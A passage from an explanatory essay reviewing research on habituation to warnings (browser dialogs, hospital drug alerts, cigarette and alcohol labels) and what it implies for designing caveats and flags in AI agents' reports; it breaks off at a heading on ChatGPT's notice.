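In most of these experiments, people lost nothing by ignoring a warning. Busse and colleagues changed that in a second study with 1,236 participants. Each dialog stood in front of an inspirational quote and named who had signed it. Participants were supposed to accept quotes signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost everything they had accumulated if they accepted an unknown one. (The researchers eventually offered everyone the full bonus.)

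The prospect of losing money reduced the share of wrong choices by 12 percentage points with the small payments and 14 with the larger ones. Among people with a plain dialog, seeing 20 harmless dialogs at the start instead of one raised the share of wrong choices by 16 points. Swipe eliminated nearly all of that increase, so it did better here than in the replication, for no obvious reason.

The 16 points are hard to interpret because people who started with more harmless dialogs also saw fewer bad ones later. They had seen more repetitions, but they also had better reason to expect the next dialog to be safe. Repetition and a low rate of real danger often occur together outside the laboratory too. A good AI agent produces both, since it makes many reports and most of them are right.

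People who lost more money the first time were slightly more careful afterwards, but the correlation was weak (0.13, where 1 is perfect). Most of those who lost money did so at the first opportunity, right after the run of harmless dialogs.

### When a new warning looks like an old notice

The experiments so far mostly habituated people to the warning they were testing. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues recruited 600 people online to measure how far habituation carries over to other messages. Participants had ten seconds to sort each picture of Batman as a cartoon or a photograph. After each picture, a notice in the browser reported their score, and they had to click "continue".

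Each person saw one unexpected message in place of the notice. Half saw it after the first picture, before they had seen any notices, and the rest saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14. Four of the five possible messages imitated real Firefox messages, and participants believed that outside websites had triggered them.

The request most similar to the score notice asked for the user's location. Based on the fitted odds, about 25% of people accepted it when it came first, and 46% when it came after 14 notices. People who saw it after the notices also answered faster, in about 3.1 seconds instead of 4.2. None of them had seen this request earlier in the task, so habituation to the request itself can't easily explain the difference. Acceptance of another request that resembled the notice, to install a browser extension, rose from about 25% to 39%, but chance could plausibly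 account for that increase.

Two other messages looked quite different from the notice. One offered to save a program, and the other to open a spreadsheet containing macros, which are small programs that can carry viruses. People were no more likely to accept either after 14 notices. The fifth message was a picture of a yellow duck, which Vance and colleagues included to check for tiredness. People reacted to the duck about as quickly late in the task as at the start, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Practice is harder to rule out, because people were also learning where to click, which would help most with messages laid out like the notice.

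The evidence suggests that similarity causes the carry-over but doesn't isolate its effect, because the four browser messages differed in what they asked for as well as in how they looked. Only about 3% of people accepted the offer to save a program even when it came first, perhaps because it had nothing to do with Batman. People also answered that message about half a second faster after 14 notices. The researchers treat this as no change, although by their own test a difference that large would occur by chance only 2% of the time. A better experiment would vary the design of a single warning.

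*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports two field experiments and another brain-scan study. Habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to warnings in these experiments too, but it carried over less when the warning looked different or required a different response. The paper's theory is that this generalization happens unconsciously, so it can affect even people who know that a warning isn't an ordinary notification. Making a new AI flag look different may therefore work better than telling users it is important.

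This advice conflicts with a basic principle of interface design, that things should look consistent. According to the 2019 paper, companies such as Apple and Microsoft publish guidelines and code libraries to keep software uniform. The experiments suggest that an AI product's flags should break that uniformity. If the agent in the billing example had to report a serious untested case, it could put the flag next to the "approve" button and ask the developer to choose which customers to test. The flag would then look different from the routine last line and require a different response.

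### From dialogs to sentences

Readers don't have to respond to a caveat in running text, so it is easier to skip than the dialogs in these experiments. Such a weak stimulus should also lose its effect faster. But people reading a report may take in a caveat in the middle of a paragraph before they realize what it is. Experiments with dialogs can't show which effect is larger.

AI users also have a harder task than the students, who knew at once that an app was forbidden when they read "Delete your photos". A developer who reads "I have not verified this" knows only that the report might be wrong, and a false statement usually looks just like a true one. People shown a plain dialog installed software about as often when the publisher's name was misspelled as when it came from the real company, even though the evidence of a problem was on the screen. The 55% and 76% refusal rates from the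 field experiment therefore probably overestimate how often people would catch errors that an AI system had flagged.

On the other hand, real stakes could make people more careful. A developer whose customers might lose their records has more reason to be careful than a student facing a vague threat to their course credit, and small sums of money made people noticeably more careful in Busse and colleagues' study. People also ignore warnings for many reasons besides habituation. *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warning* (2018) asked more than 6,000 people about real warnings in their browsers and found no dominant cause.

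Of the experiments that state their duration, the longest ran for three weeks, but people use the same AI product for months or years. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of real-time warnings about AI risks, recommends limiting redundant warnings and letting users control how often warnings appear. It also calls for longer trials, because nobody yet knows whether these measures keep people's attention once the tool is no longer new.

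## What browsers, app dialogs and hospital systems record

People heeded browser warnings more often in real use than in laboratory studies from the 2000s. Participants in those studies clicked through most of the warnings, and many security experts concluded that users don't heed them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed in the spring and summer of 2013, using telemetry, the usage reports that a browser sends to its maker if the user agrees. These warnings discouraged people from visiting a website but let them continue. The table shows how often they continued.

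| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (harmful software) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Insecure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed five of the six warnings. The exception was Chrome's warning about insecure connections, which appears when the browser can't confirm a website's identity from its certificate. Firefox's figure for the same kind of warning is less certain than the others because it comes from only about 11,000 warnings, all shown to people using test versions of the browser.

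### What separates the heeded warnings from the ignored ones

The warnings that people obeyed most were also the most accurate. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list whose false-alarm rate Akhawe and Felt call negligible. Certificate warnings are much less reliable, because a browser usually can't tell an attack from a badly configured website. Earlier research found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure websites triggered a false warning. False-alarm learning and rational neglect both predict that people will obey accurate warnings more. But habituation could also contribute to the difference, since Chrome users saw about 2.6 times as many certificate warnings as malware and phishing warnings combined.

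Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, and the warnings' accuracy doesn't obviously explain the difference. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the number of clicks explains it, although Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, yet Chrome users still continued more often. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on a certificate warning, 84% made the third. People seem to decide once whether to continue, and then make as many clicks as they need to.

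The layout of Chrome's certificate warning affected users more than its wording did. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) rewrote the warning in short, plain sentences and gave it a new layout. A bright blue button led back to safety, and people who wanted to continue had to click "Advanced" to find a link. With the old warning, users turned back 30.9% of the time. The new text raised that to only 32.1% in the old layout, but to 58.3% in the new one. When Google released the new warning to everyone, the rate at which users turned back rose from 37% to 62%.

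People obeyed the new warning without understanding it much better. In a survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers. With the new text, 49% chose the right one, up from 38% with the old text, but guessing would have produced about 50%. Some people may have turned back only because they couldn't find the link, although Felt and colleagues saw no complaints about this in Chrome's help forum.

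This approach is hard to apply to caveats, because a sentence at the end of an agent's report has no safe button to highlight. But if the developer has to approve a change, the tool could make "test this first" the prominent choice and "approve untested" a small gray link. The browser experiment suggests that this would work better than rewording the caveat.

### Do people tire of browser warnings?

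The new Chrome warning didn't seem to lose its effect over time. Adherence was still 61% several months after its release, so novelty can't explain much of the improvement. However, Felt and colleagues report that most users saw at most one certificate warning a month, which gave them little chance to get used to the warnings. The result is encouraging for rare warnings, but it is weak evidence about a caveat that a developer sees twenty times a day.

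Akhawe and Felt did find signs of fatigue in the 2013 data. Certificate warnings in Chrome named the specific problem, and people clicked through the most common type at the highest rate. They clicked through 82% of untrusted-issuer warnings, which made up 56% of the total, but only 57% of expired-certificate warnings, which made up 18%. They also clicked through about half of the untrusted-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired-certificate warnings.

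This is weak evidence of habituation, because the problems differ in more than frequency. A website whose certificate comes from an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, while an expired certificate may surprise people who have used the site for years without trouble. Akhawe and Felt also considered whether untrusted issuers were simply more common on unimportant websites, but rejected this because the type of problem made little difference in Firefox. However, their Firefox figures cover only people who had already clicked twice to get past the warning, most of whom had presumably decided to continue.

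Technical skill didn't seem to protect people either. On Firefox, Linux users clicked through 35% of phishing warnings and Windows users 9%, although Linux offers no special protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technically skilled people may feel safer or find warnings patronizing. They didn't measure skill directly, and the pattern didn't hold for every warning. Still, software developers may not pay more attention to an agent's caveats than other people would.

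### When an ignored warning comes back

A browser's design can change its adherence rate even when users behave the same way. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one suspicious website but visits another nine times despite a warning. Firefox normally stored the decision to continue, so this user would see two warnings and click through one, a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome did not store the decision, so the same user would see ten warnings and click through nine, a rate of 90%.

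In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt (2016) tested how long Chrome should keep a user's decision to override a warning. They randomly assigned users to six policies and recorded 1.6 million warnings over 28 days. Under the original policy, Chrome kept the decision until it restarted, on average slightly less than a day after it was opened. Under the other policies, the warning returned after a fixed time. They measured adherence and "regret", which they counted when someone who had overridden a warning obeyed it when it returned.

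| Chrome remembers the decision for | Adherence | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| One browser session | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

Adherence was 19 points higher under the longest policy than under the shortest, nearly as large a gain as the complete redesign produced. Weinberger and Felt hoped that fewer unnecessary warnings would make people trust the remaining ones more, but didn't measure whether this happened.

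The whole increase could come from counting fewer repeat warnings. Of every 100 warnings under the session policy, users obeyed about 56 and overrode 44. Suppose the three-month policy changed none of their decisions but prevented 25 of those 44 warnings from coming back. Users would then have obeyed 56 of the remaining 75, or about 75%. So the experiment shows that Chrome had been repeating warnings people had already overridden, but it doesn't show that the repetition had made them less attentive.

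The regret figures are more suggestive of habituation, which predicts that warnings regain some of their effect after a rest. People were more likely to obey a returning warning after months than after a day. But their circumstances may also have changed, since someone who needed a website urgently in March may not care about it in June. When a browser waits longer to repeat a warning, anyone who mistakenly continued during a real attack also stays exposed for longer. Google chose a wait of one week, which gave the highest adherence among the policies that raised regret by less than five points.

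*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, a large survey, found little sign that habituation was the main problem. No single cause dominated, people's reasons depended on the situation, and the paper concludes that designers now have to fix a range of small misunderstandings. Self-reports probably understate habituation, but it should be weak here anyway because modern browser warnings are rare, prominent and hard to skip. The same survey about a chatbot's standing notice might get very different results.

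### Dialogs that look like licence agreements

People see licence agreements far more often than security warnings, and usually have to accept the agreements to use a program. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested whether the habit of accepting carries over to dialogs that offer a real choice. The researchers showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent request in twelve versions, which varied in features such as politeness and button text.

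The more a dialog looked like a licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite requests and buttons that made the choice look voluntary reduced consent, although social psychology research had suggested that politeness would increase it. Böhme and Köpsell also used response times and visits to online help to distinguish people who considered the request from those who answered by habit. They conclude that licence agreements had presumably habituated people to accepting.

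This fits the laboratory finding that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to warnings that resemble them, and it comes from a much larger group of people in everyday conditions. But people may instead have known that a program won't run unless they accept the licence, and assumed that this dialog worked the same way. That would be a mistake about the rules rather than a failure to notice the text. Either way, an AI company that asks users to "acknowledge that output may be inaccurate" in a box with an "I agree" button should expect many of them to agree without considering it.

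### Alerts in hospitals

Hospital software alerts doctors when a prescription looks dangerous, such as when the patient is allergic to the drug or takes another drug that interacts with it. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. Doctors in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022). The software there generated 323 alerts per 100 medications ordered for hospitalized patients.

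High override rates aren't inevitable. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* (2023), also from Saudi Arabia, reports that doctors accepted between 71% and 78% of a sample of 46,000 alerts. The level of the alert can make a large difference. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a study of one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital used the higher levels for more serious problems, so the gap reflects both the danger and the form of the alert. Reminders are the most similar of the three to AI caveats, and doctors disregarded almost all of them.

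"Alert fatigue", a common explanation for these override rates, covers several mechanisms. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested two of them separately in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. One was overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitization, in which they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The records contained 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

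The results for overload were mixed. Clinicians' rate of accepting reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and those who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this last result arose because patients with complex illnesses take many drugs. The drug alerts themselves provided little evidence about overload, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

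The finding about repeated reminders may arise partly because overrides cause repeats. If a clinician overrides a reminder about a vaccination, the software will probably show it again at the patient's next visit. Clinicians who override more will then see more repeats, even if the repeats have no effect on them. Once a clinician had overridden a reminder for a patient, they overrode later repeats 88% of the time. This could be fatigue or a consistent decision about the same patient, like that of the browser user who visits the same website nine times.

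Ancker and colleagues found no evidence of desensitization when they followed six new reminders for at least six months each. They had expected acceptance to peak early and then decline, but this happened only with a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months before falling, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

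Six reminders are too few to settle the question, and the test could have missed habituation for two other reasons. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so clinicians may already have been habituated to a new one that looked like the rest. The researchers also measured acceptance by the month, whereas in laboratory experiments attention fell within the first few exposures. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors at first responded to about 50% of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, but to only about 35% after 36 weeks.

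A specific alert can stay useful for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% of these alerts in 2020 and 60% in 2024, with no significant change in between. They accepted more of them for patients with the riskier gene variants. The patient's history mattered most, with clinicians accepting 40% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and 96% for those who had not. The alert appeared only 2,361 times in five years, so clinicians had little opportunity to get used to it, and those who overrode it seem to have used information about the patient. An agent's caveat could work similarly if it were rare and tied to a particular risk.

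### False alarms outside the computer

Weinberger and Felt based their hopes on the "cry wolf" effect, which Shlomo Breznitz described in 1984. Studies of hospital monitors seem to support it. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from monitors worn by patients, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms were associated with slower or weaker responses, and some nurses switched alarms off. But a monitor that gives more false alarms also gives more alarms overall, so these studies can't show whether staff learned to distrust the alarms, became habituated to them, or were overworked.

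Tornado warnings allow a better test because they are so rare that few people could tire of the sound. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the proportion varies by place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, after adjustment for other differences.

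Surveys haven't always found the same effect. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto questioned more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they said they took protective action. People also had little idea of that rate and generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. If anything, those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

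The casualty figures measure what happened instead of what people said they did, but places with many false alarms may differ in ways that the statistics missed. The survey raises a problem for the theory, since people can't consciously discount a warning because of false alarms they haven't noticed. False alarms probably do some damage, but less predictably than the story of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Because a tornado can kill, people may shelter even when they expect a false alarm. Few AI caveats involve stakes like that, and readers probably have less patience with them.

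### What a click cannot show

Telemetry records what people did after a warning, but not why. Akhawe and Felt note that a person who clicks through may not have read the warning, or may have judged it a false alarm. Obeying a warning is just as ambiguous. Weinberger and Felt give the example of a user who sees a warning, gets distracted by her dog, and comes back later to override it. The browser counts her first response as adherence, though the warning didn't cause it.

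In the 2013 data, 47% of the people who clicked through a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back left within 3.5 seconds. Akhawe and Felt infer that people who continue often do so after less thought. But a person who recognizes a harmless warning on a familiar website also needs little time. The three-week experiment with phone apps avoided this ambiguity by telling students in advance which permissions to refuse, whereas an AI company that logs approvals of an agent's actions has no record of which ones users should have refused.

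Telemetry also can't show whether ignoring a warning was a mistake. Felt and colleagues didn't know which certificate warnings concerned real attacks, so they couldn't tell whether the redesign had protected people from attacks or mostly kept them away from harmless websites.

Hospitals can better judge whether an override was appropriate, because experts can examine the patient's records afterwards. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Overrides of allergy alerts were mostly appropriate, often because the patient had tolerated the drug before. For drug interaction alerts, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%, which suggests that the quality of the alerts or the standards of the reviewers varied widely. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), one of the reviewed studies, examined 496 overrides by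 the clinicians who overrode most often, and still found 68% of them appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. Five of the 23 reviewed studies looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of carelessness. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) recommends that hospitals also track why staff override alerts and what happens to the patients. But reasons are hard to collect. In the two Saudi hospitals with a 95% override rate, 38% of the overrides had no recorded reason.

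Expert review is also limited, because it assesses the decision and not whether the doctor paid attention to the alert. If a doctor dismisses an irrelevant alert without reading it, reviewers will call the override appropriate. By that standard, the developer in the billing example made nineteen appropriate decisions before the one that lost the customer records, even if they had read none of the caveats.

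## What decades of product labels show

*Pictorial health warnings and wear-out effects* (Woelbert and d'Hombres, 2019) cites an estimate that a heavy smoker sees the warnings on cigarette packs about 7,300 times a year. The students in the three-week phone experiment saw an average of 71 warnings, which this smoker would see in less than four days. Labels on cigarettes, alcohol and food can therefore show what happens after far more repetition than the experiments produced. Governments also change labels on known dates, often while other countries keep their old ones, so researchers can make comparisons over time and between countries.

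Researchers can rarely watch people read a pack, so they mostly have to ask them about it, and some people report warnings that don't exist. *FAS Prevention Strategies* (Hankin, 1994) reports that in June 1989, five months before US law required a warning on alcohol, about 31% of pregnant women at a Detroit clinic said there was one. In *Cross-sectional online survey of the impact of new tobacco health warnings*, 33% of respondents in Colombia wrongly said they had already seen a new set of cigarette warnings. Changes in such answers between surveys are therefore more informative than the percentage in any one survey.

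### Small text, large text and pictures

Hammond, Fong and colleagues (2007), in *Text and Graphic Warnings on Cigarette Packages*, used the International Tobacco Control surveys, which follow smokers for years, to compare 14,975 smokers in four countries between 2002 and 2005. At the start, US packs had small text on the side, unchanged since 1984. British text covered 6% of the face of the pack, Australian text covered 25% of the front, and Canadian packs had pictures across half of the pack. The share of smokers who noticed the warnings "often" or "very often" was 30% in the United States, 44% in Britain, 52% in Australia and 60% in Canada.

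Britain then enlarged its warning text to meet an international minimum of 30% of the pack. Six months later, 82% of British smokers noticed the warnings often, with no increase in the other three countries. Much of this jump must have come from novelty, because the Australian labels were only slightly smaller but had been on packs for more than eight years. After 32 months, the British figure had fallen to 68%, losing more than a third of the gain but staying far above its level before the change.

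Canada had introduced its picture warnings about two and a half years before the first survey, so Hammond and colleagues could compare the two countries' warnings after a similar time in use.

| Share of smokers | British text after 6 months | British text after 32 months | Canadian pictures after about 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the warnings often | 82% | 68% | 60% |
| Thought about quitting because of them | 42% | 38% | 45% |
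| Skipped a cigarette because of them | 12.4% | 10.3% | 14.5% |

When the warnings had been in use for the same length of time, the British text got more attention, but the Canadian pictures had more effect on what smokers thought and did. Hammond and colleagues suggest that the effects on thoughts and behavior may outlast the effect on attention. In Britain, the share of smokers who noticed the warnings fell by about 17%, while thoughts of quitting fell by about 10%, which supports the suggestion. But the share who skipped a cigarette also fell by about 17%, which does not.

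Later surveys found further decline. *Longer term impact of cigarette package warnings in Australia* (2015) found that the effect of the warnings fell over five years in Britain, Canada and Australia. In *Changes in effectiveness of cigarette health warnings over time*, Hitchman, Driezen and colleagues (2014) found that both the Canadian pictures and the US text lost effectiveness between 2002 and 2011. The pictures lost more but remained more effective throughout. The US text was already 18 years old in 2002, so even an old label can lose effectiveness. The US label is still text. In August 2026 a federal appeals court kept the government's latest plan for pictures on hold, according to *FDA's Graphic Warnings Rule for Cigarette Packaging Remains on Hold* (2026), by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

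These surveys may overstate the decline because they cover only people who still smoke. If a warning persuades the most responsive smokers to quit, they leave the sample, and its average response falls even if nobody has become used to the warning.

A warning's effect can also grow while attention to it falls. For *Over-Time Impacts of Pictorial Health Warning Labels*, Swayampakala, Thrasher and colleagues (2018) surveyed smokers in Canada and Australia every four months for two years after both countries introduced larger pictures in 2012. Attention fell as expected, but smokers unexpectedly became more likely to think about the risks and to skip cigarettes because of the warnings. Other changes may explain some of this, since Canada added leaflets about quitting to the packs and Australia banned logos and brand colors. The result is still a reason not to judge a warning only by how long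 people look at it.

### New pictures for old warnings

International guidelines recommend changing the pictures on cigarette packs from time to time. This should help if smokers are tired of particular pictures, but less if they are tired of pictures in general. Woelbert and d'Hombres tried to distinguish these two effects using online surveys from 2012 and 2014 in ten European countries. Six of the countries already had pictures on their packs, and four had only text. Nearly 12,000 people saw one text warning and several picture warnings in random order, and rated from 1 to 7 how much each caught their attention and motivated them to quit or avoid smoking.

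All but one of the pictures were new to everybody. Adding a new picture raised smokers' motivation to quit by 0.76 points in the text-only countries, but by only 0.60 in the countries that already had pictures. It also raised attention less in the countries with pictures, by 0.81 points compared with 0.91. Smokers had apparently become used to picture warnings as a type, an everyday example of habituation generalizing. Non-smokers, who rarely handle packs, showed no clear difference between the two groups of countries.

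The remaining picture was already in use in the six picture countries. Woelbert and d'Hombres compared it with new pictures for the same text, using ratings from the text-only countries to adjust for differences in the pictures' strength. Among smokers, familiarity seemed to lower the old picture's motivation rating by about 0.65 points. That is four times the general loss, but the estimate comes from one picture and 840 ratings, and the true figure could be close to zero.

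The researchers also considered whether smokers in the countries with picture warnings were just harder to impress, because the more impressionable ones had already quit. They argue that those quitters should then have raised the ratings of non-smokers, which didn't happen. This argument is only moderately strong, because most of the non-smokers had never smoked, and a few impressionable quitters would hardly have changed the average.

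Countries that changed their pictures had mixed results. Australia alternated two sets from year to year, but *Longer term impact of cigarette package warnings in Australia* found that this did no more to prevent wear-out than a single set. In Thailand, the warnings' effects on smokers' thoughts and behavior persisted after the government updated the pictures after about two years, according to earlier research that Swayampakala and colleagues summarize. One possible reason for the difference is that Australian smokers kept seeing pictures they already knew. People similarly became used to the variations in the polymorphic computer warnings.

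The size of a warning seems to matter too. Colombia has introduced new warnings every year since 2010, but they cover only 30% of the pack. After the 2018 set appeared, 59% of people said they had seen the average warning in it, compared with 33% who had wrongly said so before it appeared. The new set had little effect on what people knew or felt about smoking. An AI company that rewrites a one-line caveat in small gray type every year should probably expect a result closer to Colombia's than to Thailand's.

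People can forget a warning but still remember what they learned from it. In *Smokers' recall of Australian graphic cigarette packet warnings*, recall of the first set of pictures dropped in 2007 and partly recovered in 2008, but smokers' awareness of the diseases shown hardly declined in the two years after the pictures were introduced.

### The American alcohol label

Since November 1989, every container of alcohol sold in the United States has had to carry a warning that women should not drink during pregnancy because of the risk of birth defects. Hankin and her colleagues studied the warning's effect at a prenatal clinic in Detroit. Most of the patients had low incomes, and other health campaigns were unlikely to reach them. Nearly two years after the law took effect, 57% knew about the label, compared with 31% who had claimed to know about it before it existed.

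Light drinkers began to drink less in July 1990. The eight-month delay is unsurprising, since about 70% of liquor bottles in shops still had no label in May and June. They cut down by only about one ounce of beer a week. Women who drank at least half an ounce of pure alcohol a day, a little less than one standard drink, didn't cut down.

Even the small effect didn't last. Hankin (2002), in *Fetal Alcohol Syndrome Prevention Research*, describes a longer study of 21,127 women at the same clinic between 1986 and 1995. Their drinking was rising again by 1992, and Hankin concludes that by 1995 they had become accustomed to the message. They still remembered the label, and awareness of it peaked at about 80% in December 1992. But the awareness question covered only whether a label existed, so a woman could answer yes without having looked at one for months.

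Habituation fits this pattern, but so does false-alarm learning. Of the heavier drinkers in the earlier Detroit study, 71% had been pregnant before. Women who had already given birth were more likely to think that daily drinking was safe and that their next baby would be healthy even if they drank heavily. Hankin suggests that they believed their earlier babies were healthy. An apparently healthy child affected these women in the same way that the nineteen working changes affected the developer. The label also appeared nationwide at once, so the researchers had no unlabeled comparison group and had to adjust for factors such as unemployment.

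Some researchers think the alcohol warning label gave people little new information because most already knew the risks. *Alcohol Counter-Advertising and the Media* describes this argument and cites a study in which the label changed neither teenagers' beliefs nor their drinking. General AI notices have the same problem, since most people already know that AI makes mistakes.

New alcohol labels can still affect sales. When researchers in Yukon, Canada, tested labels that included a cancer warning, sales of labeled products fell by 6.6% and sales of unlabeled ones rose by 6.9%, according to *Alcohol Health Warning Labels*. Both figures come from the trial, when the labels were new.

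### Warnings on everything and warnings on some things

If warnings become less effective when people see them often, a label that appears on only some products should stay effective longer than one that appears everywhere. It should also be more informative, like a flag that appears mostly on wrong statements. Two laws come close to these extremes.

California's Proposition 65, passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about significant exposure to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The warnings appear almost everywhere in the state, including places that sell alcohol, but there is little evidence about their lasting effect. *Awareness of Alcohol and Cancer Risk and the California Proposition 65* used national surveys from 2017 to 2020 and found that 41.6% of Californians knew of a link between alcohol and cancer, compared with 34.1% of people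 in other states. Three decades of signs may have contributed to this gap, but Californians may also differ from other Americans in unrelated ways. In 2018 the state added a web link to the alcohol signs, amid press coverage and stricter enforcement. The study found no evidence that these changes improved knowledge.

The law has had a clearer effect on manufacturers. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely* lists chemicals that companies removed from their products, such as a cancer-causing solvent from most correction fluids and toluene from most nail polishes. A company can avoid the warning by making its product safer, so the law can protect people who never read the signs. A blanket AI notice creates no such incentive because it stays on the screen no matter how accurate the model becomes. If a coding agent could drop the words "not tested" only after running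 a test, its developer would have a reason to make it test more.

In three phases, in 2016, 2018 and 2019, Chile introduced mandatory warnings on the front of packaged foods high in calories, added sugar, sodium or saturated fat. *An evaluation of Chile's Law of Food Labeling and Advertising*, which covers the period up to 2017, found that purchases of sweetened drinks with the warning fell by more than earlier research on food labels would predict. *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat* reports that purchases of all four were down three years after the law began. But *Why Don't You [Government] Help Us Make Healthier Foods More Affordable* reports that after four years, mothers in nine focus groups in Santiago said they were tired of the labels, though they also knew more about nutrition and had come to value natural foods.

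The Chilean results are better than the Californian ones, but they only weakly support the idea that selective labels stay effective. The Californian study measured knowledge and the Chilean ones measured purchases, so nobody has compared how well the two kinds of label hold attention. Chile also restricted advertising and banned school sales of the labelled foods. Manufacturers cut sugar and other unhealthy ingredients, so a shopper who ignored the labels and bought the same products could still end up with less sugar. The mothers also grew tired of the labels, even though only some foods carried them. If labelled foods fill much of the supermarket, a family may see the labels nearly as often as a smoker sees the warning on a pack.

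Cigarette warnings also show that a warning can work without being selective. They appear on every pack, as a blanket notice does on every AI answer, and they have kept some of their effect for years. The comparison is limited, though, because every pack is dangerous and most AI answers are fine.

### From attention to behavior

A 2017 meta-analysis combined 243 results from 66 articles about warning labels. It reported effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It treated labels about safe use separately from labels that urge people to cut down or quit.

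| Purpose of the label | Attention | Comprehension | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut down or quit | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Use the product safely | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

Labels of the first kind had about twice as much effect on what people noticed and understood as on what they did. Safe-use labels showed no such drop. This is mildly encouraging for AI caveats, because "double-check the response" is about using a product carefully, not giving it up. But many safe-use labels involve a quick step, such as putting on gloves, while checking an agent's work can take an hour. These averages also don't show how long the effects last.

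More attention to a warning doesn't guarantee that people take in its words. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that pictures attracted much more attention than text alone (about 0.8 standard deviations). The pictures made no difference to how well people remembered the warning's text, and they reduced cravings by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A developer might likewise notice a brightly colored AI flag without reading which case the agent left untested.

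### Known dangers and unknown errors

Labels rarely change alone. Governments also raise tobacco taxes and ban smoking in public places, and smoking becomes less acceptable over the same years. Australia introduced its first pictorial warnings alongside a telephone helpline and television commercials, as Kühnle (2019) notes in *How Effective are Pictorial Warnings on Tobacco Products?*. This makes it hard to tell how much of a lasting effect the label caused. If the commercials stop after a few months, the label's effect can also seem to fade faster than it really does.

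Another problem with applying these results to AI is that a product label gives people a fact that stays true, while an AI caveat concerns an undiscovered error whose location changes from one answer to the next. People can learn the fact once and use it for years without looking at the label again, which may be why Australian smokers still knew about the diseases after their memory of the pictures had faded. But a developer who stops reading the end of each report won't find out that the agent skipped a test on customers without an address.

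## Experiments with general "can make mistakes" notices

Few experiments have directly tested a blanket AI notice, and they don't all measure the same thing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on people who use AI to get something done, separates three effects such a notice could have. It could raise skepticism, so that readers recognize that an answer may be wrong or need checking. It could lead them to verify the answer, which may or may not reveal the error. It could also change reliance, which is whether the answer affects their decision.

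How much people trust an answer, whether they find its errors and whether they use it can each change independently. Someone may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without finding anything wrong with it. Most experiments record only the final decision, so when a notice fails, the results don't show whether people ignored it, believed it but did nothing, or checked the answer and missed the error.

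### ChatGPT's own sentence

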